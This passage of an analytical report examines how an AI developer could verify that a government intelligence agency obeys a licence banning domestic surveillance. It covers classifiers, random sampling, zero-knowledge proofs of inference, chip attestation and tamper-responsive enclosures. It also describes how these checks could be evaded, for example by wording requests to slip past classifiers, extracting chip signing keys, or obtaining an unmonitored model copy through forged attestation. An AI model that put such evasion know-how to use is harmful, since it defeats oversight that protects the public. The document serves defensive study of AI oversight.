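| Sender | A supply officer in a foreign army | A nurse in El Paso |
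| Source | The agency's own interception abroad | A data broker |
| Use of the answer | A report on the army's supply routes | A file on 50,000 Texas residents |

The licence permits the first request and bans the second. But the model and any monitor that reads its prompts receive only the instruction and the messages. The other facts are in the system that collected the messages, the agency's purchasing and legal files, and the database that receives the translation. Changing one of those facts can change whether a request is allowed. If a court had approved surveillance of the nurse as a suspected spy, the second request might be lawful, though a strictly worded licence could still ban it.

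The terms of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement depend on similar facts. The March amendment prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The original text rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information. A prompt rarely shows whether tracking is deliberate, what constrains it, or who sold the data. The limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or policy "requires human control", and whether it does depends on what happens after the model answers. A prompt to rank the vehicles in a photograph is the same whether an officer will check the ranking or a weapon will act on it directly.

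Better cryptography does not supply the missing facts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated decision as a chain in which a person's intention becomes a program and the program turns input into output. Protected hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program produced the output from a particular input. They can also show that the program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate.

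The agency's collection system could similarly attach a signed label, such as "intercepted abroad", to each message, and the monitor could check the signature. This would prevent an analyst from inventing the label, but the label would still be wrong whenever the collection system was wrong, and it would not show what the agency did with the translation.

### A classifier that reports only totals

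The agreed classifier could run in the same protected environment as the model, using each request and any signed labels to determine whether to flag the request. The environment would then give the developer signed counts of the requests examined and the requests flagged. Attestation can show that the environment loaded the agreed classifier, and the prompts stay on the government system.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues is closely related, since it releases only a test result. One of their tests took a set of conversations, used an automatic judge to decide whether the model's answers were toxic, and produced a percentage. Monitoring a licence would be harder because the agency's monitor would have to assess months of real requests from people who might be trying to fool it, whereas Schnabl and colleagues used published benchmarks.

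At March's pace, the agency would make about 10 million requests in eleven months. Suppose 1,000 are forbidden, and the classifier flags 99 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the permitted ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,989 | 9,989,011 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9 percent of the flags are real, because permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by almost 10,000 to one. A classifier that caught every forbidden request would add only ten real flags. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would help far more, making about half the flags real.

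These error rates are invented and probably generous. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training in cooperative data centres with 95 percent accuracy, which is an easier task, and that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. A misuse classifier that wrongly flagged 5 percent of permitted requests would produce about 500,000 false alarms. A classifier that saw only the prompt also could not catch 99 percent of requests like the one about the nurse, because it would score the supply officer's messages about the same.

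The developer sees only the total of 10,989. An agency that had made no forbidden requests would produce the same total if the false-alarm rate were 0.11 percent instead of 0.10. Changes over time are easier to interpret. If flags ran at 1,000 a month and then doubled, the developer would have reason to ask why, though a lawful new mission near the Mexican border might explain the rise. But a surveillance programme that had operated since the licence began would cause no rise.

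This bears on OpenAI's promise to verify its red lines partly by running classifiers. When the company announced the deal, The Intercept (2026) wrote, "Just don't expect any proof." Publishing a count of flags would answer that criticism only if OpenAI also knew and could publish the classifiers' error rates on classified work.

Flags are much more useful to someone who can read the flagged requests. If an inspector with a clearance opened 50 of the 10,989 flagged requests at random, she would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one forbidden request (1 − 0.91⁵⁰). But she would find none if the analysts had learned to word their forbidden requests so that the classifier missed them.

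### Reading a random sample

A reviewer who picks entries at random doesn't depend on the classifier, and she can also check evidence outside the log. When she reads the nurse's messages, she can ask the analyst where they came from, look for the data broker's invoice and find out who received the translation.

If a fraction *f* of the entries is forbidden and she checks *k* of them, her chance of finding at least one is:

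1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a reviewer who checks 10,000 random entries has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. To reach 95 percent, she must check about 30,000. If each entry takes five minutes because she has to look up facts outside the log, 10,000 entries would take five months of full-time work, and 30,000 would take more than a year.

The formula assumes that she recognises every forbidden request she reads. If she recognises only half of them, 10,000 entries give her a 39 percent chance. But one discovery usually leads to others. If she finds one message from the file on Texas residents, she can search for everything else the same analyst submitted.

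If a reviewer reads 10,000 of the 10 million logged requests, chosen at random, and finds none that are forbidden, she can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about three in 10,000 are. The full log could still contain nearly 3,000 forbidden requests. That result might satisfy a developer worried about surveillance of the whole population, but it would not establish that the agency had never targeted a journalist.

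She should split her time between flagged entries and randomly chosen ones. The flagged entries are far more likely to contain the kinds of violations the classifier detects, and the random ones give her some chance of finding the kinds it misses.

Sampling needs far fewer samples when the violation is widespread. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the same formula to check that a company ran the AI model it advertised, by proving randomly chosen pieces of the computation. A company that substitutes a cheaper model gets almost every piece wrong, so a few hundred samples are enough. With the default setting, 315 samples keep the chance of accepting a response that is at least half wrong below one in a trillion, even if the company makes an enormous number of attempts. However, a company could skip just under half the computation every time and still pass. Tightening the limit to a tenth would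 take 2,073 samples. Only one in 10,000 of the agency's requests is forbidden, which is far below either limit.

### Proving that the classifier gave a verdict

Suppose the developer receives the classifier's totals but doesn't trust the agency's processors to have run it. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that doubt. It convinces a reader that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For an AI model, it works roughly like this:

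1. The prover, here the agency's computer, publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and commits to that record.
3. If the model ran correctly, the numbers satisfy a huge set of equations. The prover combines these into statements that certain polynomials are equal.
4. The prover hashes its commitments to obtain a random-looking challenge, which selects the point at which the verifier tests the polynomials.
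5. Random masking values prevent the numbers in the proof from revealing the prompt or the weights.

Testing at so few points works because different polynomials rarely agree. Two of degree 1,000, for example, have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that draws many of its challenges from about 2¹²⁴ possible values, so a false record has almost no chance of passing.

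Attestation fails if the agency extracts a chip's signing key, but such a proof doesn't depend on the hardware. Song makes a related objection to an ordinary signed receipt, calling it "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

The proofs used to be impractical for large models. A 2024 system called zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The faster method in that paper commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds, but its proof contains some of the model's weights and internal values, so it is a poor fit for secret models and prompts.

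In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference that hides the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to check which model answered them, and suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
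| Parameters in tested model | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Proving speed | 388 seconds per run | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | Not given | 41 to 50 times | About 72 to 94 times |
| Proof size | 183 kB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The FlashProve figures for speed, cost and size come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve was tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than it would if the model used them all. Maverick appears to be the largest model for which anyone has reported proofs of complete runs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference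 of Models* (2025) describes a framework for the larger DeepSeek-V3, but its benchmarks cover separate components of the model.

The agency might have enough computing capacity for this. If its requests averaged 1,024 tokens and its processors matched the one in FlashProve's test, proving a million requests on a model like Maverick would take about 2,600 processor-hours, or between three and four of its 64 processors working all month. The proofs would fill about 19 terabytes. At 21 seconds per proof on a single thread, a 24-thread computer would need about ten days to check them, assuming it could check 24 at once without slowing down. At a busier facility, with all 64 processors running the model at full capacity, proving all their work would take about 6,000 more processors, based on the heaviest load tested, where proving took 94 times as much processor time as running the model.

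According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. That proves very little about a long translation, but the limit matters less here because a classifier's verdict can be a single word. For example, a proof could show that the agreed classifier answered "permitted" when given the request committed at position 4 of the log.

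That use would extend what the two teams built. FlashProve and Sable are designed for a user who knows the prompt and wants to know which model answered it. In this case the developer has to learn the verdict without seeing the prompt, so the proof would need to refer to the log's commitment rather than to the prompt itself.

Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different runs. Sable's 32-billion-parameter model, once converted, chose the same next token as the original at 86 percent of positions in a standard text, so the agency might reject a translator altered in this way. The classifier poses less of a problem because the two sides could adopt the whole-number version from the start and test that. Song's system avoids the conversion, but it took 450 seconds to produce one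 proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so the agency could use it only on a small sample of verdicts.

If the classifier wrongly passes the request about the nurse, the agency can still produce a valid proof of that wrong verdict. Song therefore states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

### The warhead inspector's green light

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. They wanted to confirm that a sealed container held part of a warhead, but its owner could not let them learn the warhead's design. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this from 1996 to 2002. Their solution was an information barrier. Detectors measure the radiation from the container, a shielded computer compares the results with agreed thresholds, and the inspectors see only a green or red light.

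Russian engineers later built a system that checked whether the container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, which indicates weapons-grade material.

These questions were much easier to specify than "no mass surveillance". They concerned physical properties of one object, which didn't depend on who owned it or what the owner intended. The thresholds could be public because they revealed little about any particular design. Engineers could check the equipment with unclassified plutonium of known composition, and inspectors who had doubts could measure the same container again. But the nurse's messages have no measurable property that makes translating them surveillance, and the two sides' lawyers may not agree on what would count as a known example of surveillance.

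Even the warhead test could not confirm that a container held a warhead, because a plain lump of plutonium could pass all three checks. Comparing each container with a genuine warhead would be more convincing, but the inspectors would first need to know that the reference warhead was genuine. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge version of this comparison. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with counts that complement those a real warhead would produce. If the inspected object matches, every detector ends at the same total, which reveals nothing about the design.

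A developer could follow the simpler approach by replacing its broad ban with several measurable ones. The licence might prohibit any message that carries a data broker's label, and require a court order number for any request that contains an American telephone number. Software could check both rules, and the developer and the agency could agree in advance on what counts as a violation. The agency could still get around the rules, for instance by compiling a file from names and street addresses. The rules would also flag some lawful work, such as translating a foreign officer's call to a hotel in Miami.

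### Who writes and tests the classifier

In warhead inspections, the owner feared that the measuring device would leak secrets, and the inspectors feared that someone had rigged it to show a pass. A sealed classifier that judges what an AI model is being used for raises both fears.

If the developer wrote the classifier and kept its rules secret, it could make the classifier flag every request that mentioned a particular city. The monthly total would then reveal how interested the agency was in that city. The agency's security staff would therefore insist on reading the rules, but its analysts could then learn what to avoid in their requests.

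The agency could write the classifier itself, and it has information that would make the classifier more accurate, such as a list of foreign targets whose messages are safe to ignore. But that list is classified, so the developer could not check whether it also contained Americans. In one compromise, the developer would write the general rules in unclassified form, the agency would supply the secret list, and an inspector with a clearance would read both.

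The people who label examples to train and test the classifier also have to interpret the licence. Suppose a request involves a foreign officer's messages, which include replies from his sister in Houston. If the agency's staff label that request "permitted", the classifier will pass thousands like it, whatever the developer thought the ban meant. The agency and the developer could reduce this problem by attaching several hundred invented examples to the licence, with labels that lawyers for both had accepted.

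A developer could also test detection with invented examples. Like the auditor in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer could load 1,000 secret examples of forbidden requests into the agency's system in encrypted form and receive only the percentage that the classifier caught. The classifier might catch nearly all of them and still miss real surveillance requests, which the developer has never seen and may imitate badly.

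The false-alarm rate has to come from real requests, which only people with clearances can label. Suppose they label 10,000 permitted requests and find that the classifier flagged ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 percent, or 5,000 to 18,000 false flags in 10 million permitted requests. Distinguishing a rate of 0.10 percent from 0.11 percent would take about 400,000 labelled requests.

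The classifier's errors may themselves be secret, because every false alarm is a real classified prompt and a list of the requests it missed would show analysts how to evade it. Engineers with clearances could correct the software on site, but their colleagues at headquarters might learn only, for example, that it had confused addresses on the two sides of the Texas border.

Each update to the classifier would reopen the argument over what it should flag. OpenAI says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which lets it respond quickly when its classifiers fail. An agency could object that a supplier with this freedom might start flagging or blocking lawful work without warning. Requiring both sides to approve each new version would protect the agency, but the agency could then delay a version that closed a known gap. The licence could set a deadline for approval. The developer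 could at least tell from the version's hash in the attestation report when the agency was still using a classifier that the developer considered out of date.

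## When the customer owns the hardware

The developer can tell from the hash in an attestation report which classifier the agency is running, but only if nobody has tampered with the chip that signed the report. The agency keeps its 64 processors in a guarded building that the developer cannot enter, and its government has expert hardware laboratories and legal power over the companies that make the chips.

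### What chip makers exclude

A product's threat model describes the attackers and attacks its makers designed it to resist. The makers of confidential computing planned mainly for attacks over a network, because a cloud company guards its own data centers.

Petrie and Aarne note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that NVIDIA does not claim its confidential computing can resist sophisticated physical tampering. Intel and AMD also exclude some physical attacks from the threat models for TDX and SEV-SNP. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the security features of NVIDIA's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers with physical access have defeated attestation on current server hardware.

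A hospital that rents a protected cloud server can reasonably accept these exclusions, because a technician who wanted to attack the server would have to get past the cloud company's guards and cameras. But the developer wants to check the agency, and the agency controls the guards and cameras at its own site.

The protections also have flaws that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Makers can often fix firmware with an update, but a flaw in the silicon usually lasts as long as the chip.

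### From the chip to the staff

The agency could interfere with the evidence at several points, and each would require help from different people.

| Point of control | What the agency could do | Who would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Extract a signing key in a laboratory | A few specialists |
| Firmware | Have the maker sign an altered version | Engineers at the chip maker |
| Model's key | Copy it from a key module in the building | The module's administrators |
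| Certificate authority | Have the maker certify a key that no real chip holds | A few people at the chip maker |
| Building | Move or replace machines between checks | Guards and technicians |
| Staff | Choose who maintains the servers and what they may say | The staff involved |

Ansari sorts possible attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly attack the software. Well-funded groups outside government might physically attack selected chips. States with semiconductor laboratories could take a chip apart and learn how it works. Ansari argues that even a state could hardly afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. But a state that owns the hardware might need to extract only a single key.

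The government might not need a laboratory if it could get the chip maker's help. Many chips run only firmware signed by the maker, which stops an administrator from installing an altered version but doesn't help if the maker signs it. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after an outside party unlocked the phone. A chip maker might resist too, but if the order were secret, the public might never hear of it. Petrie and Aarne propose that hardware accept an update only when several named parties have signed it. If the developer were one of them, an order to the chip maker alone would not be enough to get altered firmware installed.

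Certificates have a similar weakness. If the maker certified a key that the agency had generated, an ordinary computer could pass as a genuine chip. For treaties, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each country monitoring manufacturing publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists. A developer that bought the 64 processors itself could list their public keys before delivery. The list would expose a false certificate, but not the use of a key extracted from one of the real chips.

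The number of people who would have to keep the secret also matters. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues explained that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail, so many people at the manufacturer would know. Secretly changing a whole production run would therefore be risky. But attacking one chip that the agency already owns might involve only a few laboratory staff, all used to keeping secrets.

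### What a valid report is worth

A valid signature is weaker evidence when it comes from a state than when it comes from a small company, because a state is better able to forge one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agency is cheating, and that an honest agency always produces a valid report. If a cheating agency could forge a report 80 percent of the time, a valid report should lower the developer's estimate only to about 4 percent. If forgery worked 5 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 0.3 percent.

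A visitor could learn more by examining the servers for signs of tampering, sending a nonce to the machine in front of her, and taking away a randomly chosen chip to inspect. A developer that cannot visit has only the attestation report. The chip maker's revocation list is little help, because the maker revokes a stolen key only after learning of the theft.

One forged report could also defeat several safeguards at once. It could cause the developer's key service to release the model's decryption key to a machine under the agency's full control, which would give the agency an unencrypted copy of the model with no monitor, log or counter. The earlier 77 percent calculation multiplied the developer's confidence in each premise, which assumes that the premises fail independently, but here one compromised chip could make most of them false together.

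The agency still could not change a log if the developer already held a signed head for it, and a zero-knowledge proof would still work because it doesn't depend on the chip. But neither the log nor the proof would reveal requests made to the unmonitored copy.

### An enclosure and a guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware for cases where the chip's owner may be a hostile state. It has two main parts. A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and its memory, and a guarantee processor, a small separate computer, checks what enters and leaves. On one of the agency's servers, the design might work like this:

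1. The developer encrypts the model so that only the enclosed hardware can decrypt it.
2. Each request enters through the guarantee processor, which checks that the agreed model and filter are running.
3. The guarantee processor signs a receipt for the work without including the request.
4. At the end of the month, it combines the receipts into one statement, such as "the agreed filter was active for every answer".
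5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the signing key, and the server can no longer produce valid receipts.

The proposal's example of a receipt about safeguards against military use belongs to the third step. For an intelligence agency, the safeguard would be a filter for domestic surveillance. In another example, closer to a developer's situation, one state's AI model runs on protected hardware in another state, which can use the model privately but cannot copy it or remove its safeguards. The proposal treats weapons as a harder case. A chip in a drone might be able to prove what limits its software contains, but it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swapped the chip when a war began.

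The agency would also worry about a device that sees all its requests. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that each side can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. This could ease the Pentagon's fear of sabotage by a supplier, though it would mean checking three supply chains.

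The enclosure has to keep tools out while letting air or liquid through for cooling, since a current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts. Some repairs would also require opening the enclosure, and each opening would be an opportunity to tamper. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and most of the unexpected ones came from hardware problems. At the same rate, 64 chips would have about one interruption a month, though many would not require anyone to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that an enclosure can stay closed after a few failures.

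Nobody knows how well such an enclosure would resist a state. Four devices on the market have the highest rating under the government's FIPS 140 standard, and nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM model. But one person Baker and colleagues interviewed said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate what defeating the best current enclosures would cost per device, but they conclude that states can probably do it. They also mention rumours that the US government has secretly done more advanced work. If the rumours are true, the customer may know more than the developer about building and defeating these enclosures.

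Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their individual estimates add up to about 50 to 90 person-years, and possibly more for the most sophisticated checks. Adapting existing seals and cameras would take two to ten of those person-years, and these could be in use within one to three years. The full system could follow in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing servers. If chip makers had to build it in, changing the leading designs might take one to four years.

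These estimates date from April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale use by 2027. A year later, Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for the approach in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms.

According to the proposal, even a finished system would probably need occasional physical inspections in its early versions, and therefore a register of each device's owner and location. The agency would have to let someone check its enclosures, although the hardware's main appeal to the agency is that it might keep outsiders away.

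### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for international agreements, so that verification does not rely on any one device. Each layer could in principle detect a violation on its own. The design is for large data centres, but most of the layers could apply in some form to the agency's eight servers.

| Layer | How it would work at the agency | Readiness | Access it needs |
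|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they used | Basic versions are common; strong ones need research | Random inspections, unless the chips are tamper-proof |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of data passing between chips or servers | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware | Installation and random inspections |
| Physical sensors | Sensors measure power use, and trusted chips rerun samples of the work | Important technical problems remain | Installation, inspections and a secure place for the trusted chips |
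| Whistleblower programme | Staff report violations confidentially | Mostly ready | Regular meetings with staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Mostly ready | Meetings with staff |
| National intelligence | A state collects its own evidence | In use for other agreements | None that the agency must grant |

The layers can protect one another. A secret effort to defeat the chips needs people to plan and carry it out, and one of them might reveal it. To make it harder for the government to silence staff, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet them regularly in person.

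Three of the layers rely on people. They are the easiest to set up quickly but the least suitable for a developer to operate. The agency's staff generally could not describe classified work to a company interviewer who lacks a clearance, and a company cannot lawfully spy on its own government. An inspector general could run interviews and a reporting programme, though few people might know about a small secret project.

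In one sensor-layer arrangement that might suit the agency, both sides would set up a small cluster of trusted chips to rerun selected work and compare the results with the agency's records. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the agency, as the party under inspection, would control the room and check everything that left it. The agency could therefore limit the output to one word, "match" or "mismatch". But the developer's representatives would have to enter the building or trust someone else to go in.

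Replacing chips that have a permanent flaw would be a serious obstacle for a treaty. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the agency's 64 would cost about $1.9 million, so the agency could more easily adopt better hardware when it became available. But a chip company would have little reason to develop that hardware for one agency, and development alone could cost many times what the agency's chips are worth. Developing it makes more financial sense if many governments or commercial customers want the same protection.

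### Checking workloads in detail

Ansari's 2026 paper rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". According to the paper, attestation based on commercial products is close to ready, but the version needed here, which must withstand a state with physical access to the hardware, still needs research.

Ansari also rates detailed verification of what AI chips have been doing as research-stage. Ansari quotes an earlier assessment by Lennart Heim and colleagues that this is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", and adds that confidential computing is approaching this capability.

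Part of Ansari's reasoning is out of date. The paper says that GPU confidential computing does not yet support groups of chips, but NVIDIA now documents a protected arrangement of eight chips. That removes one obstacle to monitoring the agency's servers. Physical attack remains a weakness, and a check that runs inside protected memory depends on the chip that protects that memory.

By contrast, Ansari considers physical inspection of data centres deployable now. It requires inspectors and permission to enter, but no new technology. The highest of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* also includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware. A developer that cannot enter the building therefore cannot use the most mature method for checking whether the agency has tampered with the chips.

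### Seals that nobody checks

Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every attempt to alter it. No known product is certain to do this against a state, so designers usually settle for tamper-evident or tamper-responsive hardware. Tamper-evident hardware, such as a server with a numbered seal, shows signs of an intrusion afterwards. Tamper-responsive hardware detects the intrusion and reacts, for example by erasing its keys.

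Ansari argues that AI agreements should follow the example of nuclear inspection and aim to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne agree for checks on past use. For promises about future use, they want hardware that disables itself if tampered with, because an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could break a seal openly and keep using the chip.

Seals work well when a cheater has to tamper with many machines and inspectors can visit. If a country altered 1,000 of its 10,000 AI chips, checking 30 at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The agency might need to alter only one of its eight servers. A visitor could check all eight in a day, but a developer that never visits won't see the broken seal.

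Tamper-responsive hardware can signal tampering to people outside the building. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly report "all OK" and that someone investigate any chip that misses a report. They also suggest deriving the signing key from the electrical properties of a fine mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the hardware can no longer reproduce the key. In either case, the developer would learn of an intrusion when valid receipts stopped.

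But the receipts would also stop if a power supply failed. If the agency reported a fault, the developer would have to either get someone to inspect the machine or accept the agency's explanation. The method also assumes that the sensors react before an expert attacker can disable them, which is uncertain if the attacker is a state.

More drastic responses would be worse for the agency. Petrie and Aarne discuss charged capacitors that burn out the chip and a more experimental option, a reactive material called nanothermite that melts parts of it. With either one, a false alarm could destroy a server in the middle of an operation. Erasing a key would do less harm, because the agency could restore service once the developer or an inspector had checked the machine.

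A seal may have some value even if nobody plans to inspect it. An inspector general, a court or Congress might examine the hardware years later, and that possibility could deter an agency from tampering with it. This would work only if the licence required the agency to keep retired chips instead of destroying them, and if the seals were hard to copy. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, so the developer should photograph each seal's unique marks on the day of installation and keep the photographs.

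### Treaty partners and suppliers

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces directly. Each side accepted inspections partly because it wanted to conduct its own, and if one refused, the other could too. Baker and colleagues add that host-country officials accompany nuclear inspectors throughout, which reduces the risk of spying, and that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

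A developer can't trade access to its own building for access to the agency's. The agency doesn't need to enter the developer's building, and the government can already inspect the company as a condition of its facility clearance. The developer can withhold a future model or go to court, but neither gives it a right to enter a classified facility.

The two relationships also differ in what each side loses if the agreement fails. A simple model in the flexible-guarantees proposal treats an AI treaty as a way to avoid a dangerous race. In this model, the treaty could hold if both sides believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, early detection limits a cheater's chance of winning to 75 percent, and neither side values victory much more than the existing balance of power. Each side then has a reason to preserve the treaty, and so to provide convincing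 evidence of compliance.

An agency that breaks its use limit faces no such race with its supplier. It may have to find another developer if the agreement ends, which could be expensive and disruptive, but the developer's restraint doesn't protect the agency the way one country's restraint protects another. The agency therefore has less reason to accept intrusive checks, and the developer has less reason to assume that the agency will avoid anything that looks suspicious.

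### Guarding against rogue units

The attacker considered so far is the agency as a whole. A government that intends to keep to the licence may still worry that one of its own units won't. Its leaders might want the evidence themselves to check on their units, and hardware that a state could defeat might be good enough for that.

In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which people had deliberately misused surveillance systems, in some cases to spy on their partners. A similar employee at the hypothetical agency would have far fewer resources than the state. She could not order a chip maker to sign false firmware, and she probably would not have access to a semiconductor laboratory. She would also have to hide her work from colleagues, guards and inspectors.

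Petrie and Aarne think attestation based on current products would probably fail against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. But they say it may be enough to regulate companies within one country, where a major effort to defeat the system would be hard to hide. Ansari likewise rates workload attestation as a strong fit for domestic rules and a weaker one for international treaties. Neither source discusses a rogue government unit, but such a unit, like a company, would have to work inside a system that other people control.

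The agency could make unmonitored use harder to hide by dividing responsibility for the system. One office could maintain the servers, a second could hold the key module, and the inspector general could keep the seal records and a copy of the log. A surveillance team that wanted an unmonitored copy of the model would then need help from people in several offices. The inspector could also visit without notice, open the enclosures and compare the chips with the original list, which would make the seals useful again.

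Much of this could use equipment that agencies can already buy. The servers would need confidential computing, which slows them only slightly, and data centres usually have security cameras. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends that governments consider requiring tamper protection and attestation when they buy chips for high-security work, provided this doesn't seriously hamper purchasing. The agency would also gain protection against foreign spies and a way to answer false accusations from its own staff.

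The inspector general could send the developer a short signed statement that she had checked the seals, the software and a sample of the log. The statement's value would depend on her independence from the agency's leaders, but the developer would no longer have to trust the people who used the model every day.

This arrangement would not help if the leaders themselves approved the forbidden use. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. A similar programme would have the support of the officials who control the building, the keys and the staff. It might also rest on a secret legal opinion that the work was not prohibited surveillance. The agency could then use the approved model on untouched hardware and truthfully report that every seal was intact.

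## Security authorization and what may cross the boundary

Even if an agency's leaders intend to follow the licence, a government official must accept the risk of running the developer's monitor on a classified network before the agency can install it. Security staff must then decide what may leave the building before the agency can send out the monitor's receipts.

### Who approves a classified system

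A system's authorizing official decides whether to accept its risk and grant it an authorization to operate. For intelligence agencies, the main rules are in ICD 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reissued in October 2024. It requires the authorizing official to be a government employee. A developer can supply evidence for the decision but cannot make it. The official appoints a separate security assessor to examine the system, then authorizes it, authorizes it with conditions, or refuses.

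The official has to weigh mission needs and cost against counterintelligence, privacy and civil liberties. An official worried about domestic surveillance could presumably make the usage log a condition of authorization. The agency would then owe the log to its own government, whatever happened to the developer's licence.

An authorization covers one system in one setting. If the agency had approval to run its 64 processors on a Secret network, an official would have to evaluate the system again before it ran on a Top Secret one. Agencies normally accept each other's assessments without repeating the tests, although they should test whatever differs in the new setting. Their networks are connected, so a risk one agency accepts in effect falls on all of them. An official who objects to another agency's decision can take the dispute to the intelligence community's chief information officer.

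The military has its own process, set out in the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). Staff prepare, categorize the system, select, implement, and assess safeguards, obtain an authorization, and then monitor the system. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which replaced the framework, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*.

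The new process has not fully replaced the Risk Management Framework. The Department of Defense's chart of the process, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, fits the framework's seven steps into five phases and still includes authorization. In late August 2026, the Department of War's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the framework as in force. The new process puts more weight on what happens after approval. Automated monitoring feeds a dashboard and supports a continuing authorization, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that has become too dangerous.

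### The controls behind an authorization

Both processes draw on NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency. CNSSI 1253, a companion document for national security systems, sets out which ones apply. Staff separately rate the harm from losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and each rating requires its own safeguards. The translation system would probably rate high for confidentiality. If analysts also needed it for hostage rescues, it might rate high for availability, which would make it hard to justify a licence that stops the model at midnight.

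The catalogue's audit controls already resemble the developer's log, so a tamper-evident log should look familiar to an assessor. The controls require records of what happened, when, where and who did it, and these records must be protected against alteration and deletion. Optional additions include cryptographic protection, storage on a separate machine, and shutting a system down if logging fails. But these controls protect the agency from its users and administrators, whereas the developer wants protection from the agency. An ordinary security log may also record that an analyst used the translation program but omit the message.

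The supply-chain controls cover where components came from, whether they are genuine and whether anyone has tampered with them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, goes further for the military. It requires machine-readable evidence of the components, build process and security of all software on the department's networks, and suppliers must report serious vulnerabilities as a condition of deployment. The instruction does not override the intelligence director's authority over intelligence systems, so the agency in the invented case might have to meet only part of it.

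Renting a classified cloud adds another approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency first grants the cloud service a provisional authorization based on the Pentagon's cloud security requirements, which vary by impact level. The customer's authorizing official must still approve the system that runs there. The cloud company's approval therefore does not cover a developer's monitor later installed on its servers.

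### When a change needs fresh approval

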